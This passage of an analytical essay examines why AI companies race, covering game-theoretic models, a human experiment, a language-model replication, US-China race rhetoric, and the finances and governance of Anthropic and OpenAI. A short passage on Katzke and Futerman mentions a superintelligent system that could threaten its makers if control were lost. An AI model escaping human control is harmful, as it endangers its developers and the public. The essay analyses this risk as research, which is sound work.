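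The predictions are sensitive to κ. If an early finish helped half as much, companies would put 8% of their computing power into research and take 29 months. If it helped twice as much, they would put in everything except the 5% reserved for safety and finish in under 15 months. The fit determines only the product of κ and the prize share π, so a separate estimate of κ would allow a real test. Someone could get one by studying how much lasting business companies have won by releasing a model several months before their rivals, and then check whether the predicted speed matches what the companies do.

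For some plausible inputs, companies would put more than half their computing power into research even if a lottery decided who won the prize. This happens if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% and companies ignore most of the danger. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff, where the risk ought to be higher. If takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on 50%, and with κ fixed at 0.075, they would race as fast as they could.

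The case for delay depends on researchers learning about safety while capabilities advance slowly. Gan estimates the rate of learning by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it as the result of a whole system of risk assessments, not of a pause. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only add exposure to risk, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

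The 33-fold difference between the two thresholds also depends on a discount rate of 3% a year, which is low for investors in a fast-growing industry. At 12% a year, the common rule would require V to be at least 1%. The fit keeps the racing threshold at 8.25%, so the difference would fall to about eightfold.

Finally, the common rule is best for the companies, but not necessarily for anyone else. Gan leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which favour going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people who don't own part of an AI company, which favours going slower.

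### Whether more companies make the race faster

Starting a frontier company adds a competitor, whatever the founders' reasons. In Gan's model, each added competitor raises the value a company demands before it will accept a month of delay, from 5% with two companies to 8.25% with three and 10.6% with four. This is because each company has one more rival that could win the prize, and its own research is a smaller part of the total danger.

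| Number of companies | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

On these figures, a founder who starts a third company alongside two existing ones brings powerful AI forward by almost ten months, even though the new company is no more reckless than the others. This is close to what critics say about OpenAI and Anthropic. But the estimate assumes that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many companies there are. If each company adds a fixed amount of danger, the effect of competition is largest with three companies, and with more than three, each company may do less research. The chance of catastrophe still rises in every case Gan calculated, because more companies are running dangerous models.

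In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that competition is most dangerous between two players and that adding more makes each one more careful. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe kills everyone if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

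In Polborn's model, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins when there are many companies, but it adds just as much danger. Extra competitors therefore reduce the temptation to be reckless, as long as companies care much less about winning than about survival. In Gan's main case, extra competitors increase the temptation because each company's share of the danger shrinks as others join. That share doesn't shrink in Polborn's model, because the most reckless company puts everyone at risk. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a catastrophe is likely to come from the single most reckless company or could come from any of them, which nobody knows yet. In both models, going from one developer to two makes things worse.

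Competition could even delay releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also wait so they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. A company that delays a release could still develop its next model at full speed.

### If companies published everything at once

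Sharing every discovery would end the race in Gan's model. If all companies published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would advance everyone's models, so no company could still treat most of the danger as somebody else's. The companies would slow to 0.06% research, the same pace as under the common rule, even without a rule to bind them.

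The model requires every company to publish everything without delay. If a company published late, it would be ahead in the meantime, and if it kept some research private, it would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign companies could also use the findings without publishing their own. Google's publication of the transformer and OpenAI's papers on scaling helped competitors catch up and probably sped AI up, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the model, because both companies published only some of their findings and competed on the rest.

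In the model, sharing also does not directly speed up research, because the common pool advances with the average of the companies' research, not the total. Real researchers who could see everyone's results would repeat less work and so move faster. Companies could offset this by doing less research, as long as they all wanted to go slowly. Since Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report partly because it might speed up other developers, the industry is far from the conditions the model requires.

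### When only one company slows down

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three companies cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% and the other two respond in their own interest. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

The effect on timing is smaller still. By the arrival formula, companies that put 35% into research finish in about 20 months, so if one company almost entirely stops capability research, it delays powerful AI by about two months, compared with 51 months under a common rule.

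Most of the fall in risk comes from the company's own models, which caused a third of the danger. Even if the rivals didn't slow at all, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61%. If the danger comes mainly from whichever company finishes first, one company's restraint would reduce the risk by much less than 27%.

Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. If only one company cuts its research to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, whereas a rule holding all three companies to 10% would lower it to 52%.

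When one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N−2) times B, and speed up if it is less. For three companies that threshold is three times B, which is the prize Gan assumed in the main case, so a slight restraint there has almost no effect on rivals.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic that one company's example can influence others. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly and invest in safety, they should slow down as well. But a company that can quietly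 speed up again at any time may struggle to convince them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan's main result about the number of companies. Where Gan gives every new company its own computing power, they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and they find that the industry still shifts resources from safety to speed.

They also find that AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it only when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Firms race even then, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. As Dziuda put it, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

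Suppose a company believes there is a 40% chance that its rivals will cause a catastrophe, in which it would lose 20 points. If it stays out, it expects to lose 8 points. If it joins, it gives up 1 point and, if there is no catastrophe, has an even chance of winning 10. Even if joining raises the chance of catastrophe to 45%, the company expects to lose only 7.25 points, so it joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly that when countries race to AGI, a danger they all share cancels out as each compares its options.

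The existing risk cancels out completely only if the new company adds nothing to it. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 50%, the company would expect to lose 8.5 points and would do better to stay out. A founder who says that the risk exists anyway is assuming the new company adds little to it, and founders are unlikely to be impartial about how much it adds.

Speed and danger can also move in opposite directions. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few competitors, firms can use extra resources to increase both safety and speed. Restricting computing power could then delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. The researchers suggest that governments limit the number of competitors and support those that remain,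 or fund a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to be more careful.

The model could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it. They may want a rule that binds everyone because it would free them from a race that none of them can leave without losing ground to the others. A company could also ask for regulation to keep out newcomers. One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether the company supports limits on its own internal research as well as on smaller competitors.

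## When rivals hold back without being forced

Competition doesn't always produce a race. If the chance of catastrophe in the two-company game rises from 5% to 20% and the prizes stay the same, the average results change:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| A races | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (−36 instead of −52). But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (0 instead of −20). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain the other will cooperate has no reason to defect, so the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust.

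The amount of trust A needs depends on the danger. As long as there is no catastrophe, racing improves A's average result by 20 points whatever B does. It adds to the danger only if B holds back, because otherwise B would take the same risk anyway. If q is the chance of catastrophe, A should hold back when it thinks the chance that B will do so is greater than

(1 − q) / 9q

This comes to 81% when the chance of catastrophe is 12%, 44% when it is 20%, and 26% when it is 30%, so the companies need less trust in each other when the technology is more dangerous.

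### Two companies and a safety threshold

Real companies can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, and only then, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

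Until a disaster happens, company i earns profits at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. In the simplest case the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. If the risk grows with distance above the threshold, λ is the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive.

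Suppose both companies are exactly at the threshold. If they both race instead of keeping pace with the threshold as it rises, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the risk λ. When λ is smaller than that gain, racing is better for both, so they can't sustain restraint.

Suppose one company is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the risk for as long as its lead lasts. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows, so β doesn't affect the choice. Slowing is therefore worthwhile when λ is larger than (1 − g)α, even if the rival never slows.

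These two comparisons divide the possible levels of risk into three regions. The last column applies them to an example in which a company's profits grow by 20% a year when it races, its rival's racing reduces them by 10% a year, and safety advances at half speed.

| Risk above the threshold | What is stable | Yearly risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% |
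| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing | 5% to 10% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 10% |

"Stable" here means that neither company can gain by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its plan.

The middle region works like a stag hunt. If the risk is 9% a year and companies discount future profits at 30% a year, pacing together is worth 4 years of current profits to each company and racing is worth about 3.4, so both would rather pace together. But if they are level and only one slows down, the other still takes the frontier above the threshold, and the slower company loses ground without being any safer.

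The companies' beliefs about each other therefore decide the outcome in this region. Two pairs of companies with the same technology, investors and risks could develop AI at very different speeds because one pair expects restraint and the other expects a race. Replacing the leaders would change nothing unless the new ones had different expectations. If they trusted each other, they could change the outcome a great deal.

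Companies can't easily create that trust by talking. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. But each company gains when its rivals slow down, so a company that planned to race would also have reason to praise restraint.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because companies would give up less growth by staying at the threshold. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies race harder when safety research improves. In both models, though, better safety research can make powerful AI arrive sooner. Companies that pace move exactly as fast as the threshold, so they speed up when safety research does.

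### How the companies pace

Under the model's pacing strategy, two companies that are level and below the threshold race up to it, then advance as it rises. If they are a little above it, both pause until safety catches up. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether to wait or keep racing. A leader that waits gives up its advantage, but it knows that its rival will also pace once they are level.

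No contract or regulator enforces this. Each company follows the strategy because it expects the other to do the same. Under a harsher version, which can also sustain pacing, both companies pace until one departs from the plan, after which both race forever.

The pacing strategy can fail if AI is already far ahead of safety, because a pause then means a long wait during which profits don't grow and the risk of disaster continues. In the example, two evenly matched companies facing a 9% yearly risk would pause if safety could catch up within about 15 months. At a 6% risk, they would pause only if it could catch up within about four and a half months. If catching up would take longer, they race, even though both are following the strategy. Someone who believes alignment research is many years behind should not expect this kind of self-restraint to help much.

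Companies in the model also know how large the risk is and where the threshold lies. Real companies disagree about both, and one that believes the risk is in the lowest region will race whatever its rival promises. There are also more than two frontier companies, so one that doubts the danger could undermine an understanding among the rest. However, the only cost of a disaster in the model is lost profits. Leaders who also care about the people a disaster would harm would find restraint easier.

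### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between internal and public models as a fixed delay between developing a capability and releasing it. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead during the delay. Its rival may start racing as soon as it finds out, but can't undo the lead.

In the lowest region of risk, pacing is unstable however short the delay. In the highest, companies can sustain it with any delay. In the middle region it works only if the delay is short enough, and applying the model's formula to the same example gives these limits:

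| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. A six-month delay would ruin cooperation at a 5.5% risk but make no difference at 9%.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. But such reports could also help rivals go faster, as Anthropic feared METR's could. An evaluator could partly avoid this by publishing how capable a model is without explaining how the company built it.

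The model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A real hidden system can help build its successor, which would make a secret lead more valuable, and it can cause harm inside the company.

### People playing the race for money

Experiments can partly answer whether people restrain themselves in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired those who passed a comprehension test. Each player headed a company and chose in every round between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

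Players earned 1 point each in a round if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could lose all their points from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

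Under these rules, players do badly in an all-out race but can gain a lot from a small advantage. When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always play unsafe for nine rounds can expect about 7 points each, while two who always play safe get 59 each. But a player who makes one unsafe move against a safe opponent wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. Perfect restraint is therefore hard to sustain even when the maximum risk is this high.

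In all, 340 people finished the game, and the main analysis covers 338.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe moves from round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with the 90% maximum than with the 60% maximum, but they didn't. Players' choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played the race either. People played unsafe somewhat more often with the 10% maximum, but the researchers added that version later, and about 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant.

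Players' choices had more to do with what their opponents did. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This looks like the distrust that leads to the worse outcome in a stag hunt. But in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being less safe overall, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. So some of what looks like copying may reflect some pairs being generally less safe than others.

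The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to play unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so it is plausible that falling behind causes recklessness, but a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

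The game also leaves out shared danger, the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A setback in the game hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could destroy both companies. A better test would expose both players to the same danger and vary how much each can see of the other's progress.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with seven language models as players. The table compares the models' unsafe moves in the first five rounds with the human players'.

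| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, but people barely reacted to the maximum. Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of one model, so GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% does not mean that it played like a person.

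A short instruction could affect behavior more than the rules of the game. When the prompt described the company's head as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play in either model, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

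It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models might have done much better, but the researchers did not give them the test. For now, the results are more useful for designing such experiments than for predicting what AI companies will do.

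### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a stag hunt, each player does best to hold back if the other does too, so persuading one player that the other is racing can start a race. It changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the other player does. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were already considering the dangers of a race narrative, as well as those of an actual race, in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Most of the argument since then has been about the United States and China.

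Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

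Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China isn't racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, they write, and its leaders have not made AGI a national target. The government mainly wants companies to use AI throughout the economy. Transformer adds that the main national plan for this, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. It also reports that the government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

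Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could fulfil itself, as a 2025 meeting in Shanghai suggests. The American government had just published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar concern in a collection of essays from Cambridge, whose contributors think the arms-race framing matters less for its accuracy than for its power to become self-fulfilling.

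Others think the rivalry is real whatever people call it. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. He sees little sign of an arms-control agreement (Ferguson 2026). *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post that disagrees with advocates of racing, reports that they often say China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, American rhetoric can't be the cause of the rivalry.

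Some of the critics' own evidence supports this side. American alarm began after China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the rhetoric was at first a response to a real ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. Their companies spend far less than their American rivals, but China has fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so the lower spending doesn't show that China is unwilling to race.

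Still, a country can compete to sell AI and use it widely without trying to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry is inevitable for now. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and urged the United States not to provoke it into doing so. The public evidence best supports that reading of China, though a secret project might leave few public traces early on.

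In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premise of those who want to race, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this same advantage makes a race dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

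Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Other country cooperates | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The printed table swaps the 0s and 2s, which would make cooperation best in every case and contradict the paper's argument.) With these numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give both sides enough confidence to cooperate.

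But these payoffs are only an illustration, and a country would need much more trust in its rival if racing looked less dangerous. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 9 instead of 2, and a mutual race 5 instead of 1, a country would need to be 83% confident that its rival would hold back. If racing against a restrained rival were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman write that any "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer restraint. That claim is too strong, because the danger has to outweigh what a government expects to gain by winning, and governments may be overconfident about their ability to control the technology.

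Leaders' beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as their beliefs about each other. Talk of a race can distort both by making the rival seem determined and the prize seem worth almost any risk. It may also overstate what racing achieves. An article in Lawfare points out that others quickly copy advances in AI, so a country that rushes ahead often speeds up its competitors too.

None of this would end the competition between American companies, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say are racing each other to AGI. Talk of China affects that race mainly by making it harder to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home, and cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Such regulation could make models safer but could not give companies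 the shared delay that many of their leaders say they want.

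## Pressure from investors, hiring and AI-assisted research

Even if every frontier company trusted its rivals to hold back, each would still be under pressure to move quickly. It would have computing bills to pay and investors who expected growth. Some of the people who wanted to go slowly would already have left, and the latest model would make the next one easier to build. Part of this pressure still comes from competition, though.

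### Computing bills that revenue has to meet

Data centres take a long time to finance and build, so a frontier company has to order computing power before it knows how much its customers will want. It may owe money for idle chips if it orders too much, and it has to rent more at short notice for a higher price if it orders too little. Once it has signed the contracts, it needs its revenue to grow roughly as planned.

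Anthropic disclosed its future spending commitments when it prepared to sell shares. By November 2026 they totaled about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

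Anthropic owes much of this money however little computing it uses, but its customers have committed to paying it far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the prospectus for investors, that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

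Anthropic's revenue has so far kept growing, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, computing cost the company about twice its revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this fell to 55% a year later because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity ordered in advance. If growth stalled, computing could take up a larger share of revenue again. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), while four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would have to take in about $129 billion that year, almost twice its current pace.

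But Anthropic has plenty of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November brought in about $117 billion after fees. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale included $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together these sums would cover the year's committed bills more than three times over even if no customer paid anything. The third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million, and it included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic could therefore afford to develop more slowly for a year or two, but the roughly $825 billion due after that would be harder to cover.

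OpenAI has less room to slow down. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's latest quarterly results, and *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives its computing commitments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
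| Future commitments | $895.4 billion, over many years | $750 billion, through 2030 |

OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar it took in. Its commitments average at least $150 billion a year, more than four times the $35 billion of revenue it expects for 2026. It expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027 even if revenue triples, and in December it was still struggling to raise $20 billion. It therefore has to keep convincing investors that its next models will earn far more than its present ones. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

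Revenue seems to depend on having good models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter (47%, after 144% in the second) largely on a period when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The summer may also have reduced demand. If Mowshowitz is right, however, falling behind a rival hurt Anthropic, so this is also evidence that competition causes much of the financial pressure.

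A company with no rivals could raise revenue by finding new customers for its existing models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent only $2.4 billion serving customers. Most of its computing bill went to research and future models. If it stopped developing models, it could be very profitable until its customers found something better elsewhere.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing and also compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If Anthropic closed, they could use those chips themselves or rent them to others, so the remaining companies would have the same bills and possibly cheaper computing. If all the companies slowed together, they would still have to pay their bills, but none would lose customers to a better model. The pressure to move fast would be weaker, although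 a long slowdown could ruin a company that had borrowed expecting rapid growth.

### What founders and trustees can resist

Shareholders can usually replace a board that gives up profits, but Anthropic's can't. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, while the ordinary shares carry the rest. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

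The founders' share controls the election of three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees choose their own successors, so investors can't vote them out directly. But the trust agreement isn't public, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

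Formal control can also fail when the staff oppose it. When OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse and got him back. A trust that tried to halt a profitable company would need many of the staff who build the models to accept the decision.

Votes also can't cancel a lease. Anthropic's suppliers own non-voting shares, but their contracts determine when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Pressure from a falling share price would be harder to avoid, because a lower price would make raising money more expensive and shares less attractive as pay.

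Anthropic's founders can therefore slow down without losing their jobs as long as they can afford it, which they currently can. That makes it difficult to blame shareholders for the company's speed. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic postponed a training run a month later anyway. OpenAI's leaders have less freedom to slow down because they need new investors much sooner.

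### Who stays and which companies can raise money

A company can become more committed to speed without anyone changing their mind. For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, 300 of whom want to slow down. Each year 20% of that group leaves, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the company fills the vacancies from applicants, 30% of whom want to slow down. After three years, the share of employees who want to slow down has fallen only to 25%, and in the long run it settles at 18%. If only 15% of new recruits want to slow down, the share falls to 20% after three years and eventually to 8%. Departures alone change a company slowly, and hiring matters more, especially at companies growing as fast as AI developers.

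Some well-known departures fit the pattern. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, Coxon left both companies, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project. But people in this industry change jobs often and for many reasons. Showing that the companies lose worried staff faster would require comparing how often worried and unworried employees leave, and no such comparison is public. There is even less evidence about whom the companies pass over for promotion. Promotions could matter more than departures, because a handful of people decide when to train a model.

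People inside the companies are still concerned, as the 2026 letter on pacing showed. Kokotajlo told Mills that companies still invite him to speak to their staff, who keep asking one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Selection may therefore have removed few of the people who worry and more of those who would refuse to continue. Those who stay can be sincerely worried and still help build the next model on schedule.

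Some critics argue that safety staff get their way only when the company has to give up little. They point to OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had, reportedly never delivered that much, and later dissolved the team. Defenders of working at AI companies reply that safety researchers can still get a lot done with a modest share of the chips, and that capability teams resent giving up that share much less than postponing a release. This is a reasonable argument for taking such a job, but it also implies that safety staff have more influence over how a company builds a model than over when, and only the timing directly affects acceleration.

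The best counter-argument is that these employees are hard to replace. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an AI venture capitalist recalls hearing that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and reports that the best-paid researchers earned $5 million a year or more. Employees have used the bargaining power this gives them to oppose military contracts and to get executives to create new oversight bodies. The scarcity of staff also explains why Amodei thinks responsible practices spread through recruitment.

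These are real changes in company decisions, but none of the examples involves a delayed model. The clearest case of staff overturning a decision was the return of Altman, the chief executive whom the board had removed. *Researchers United?* concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that others replace those who resign, "often with similar ideas". If the replacements share the concerns of those who left, resignations don't make the workforce less cautious, but they don't slow its work either. Employees will also have less bargaining power as models take over more of their work.

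Fundraising selects among companies in a similar way. OpenAI stopped relying on donations once it saw what computing would cost, and costs have risen enormously since. Safe Superintelligence's initial $1 billion would cover about five days of the spending Anthropic has already committed to for the coming year. A company that can't raise money on that scale may survive, but it won't train the largest models.

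Investors seem to reward revenue, and they don't necessarily prefer the more reckless company. In late 2026 they valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion while OpenAI struggled to raise money at $1.25 trillion, even though Anthropic had the stronger reputation for safety. Dina quotes one investor in both companies who thinks the gap should be at least 20%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would suggest that Anthropic expected investors to dislike a promise to make them.

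If one AI company closed, most of its staff and investors would move to the others, and selection for speed would continue. If all the companies slowed together, people who wanted to slow down would have less reason to leave, and no company would lose investors for being slower than the rest. But the people in charge would still be those who had risen when moving fast was rewarded, and some of them would probably look for ways around the limit on speed.

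### Models that speed up work on the next model

A model can now do much of the work on its successor. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae, citing the company's filing, reported in October that Claude's share was above 90% by September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

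If both figures for engineers use the same measure, their output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Research didn't speed up nearly that much, so the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. A model can write unnecessarily long code, or tests that nobody would have bothered to write before.

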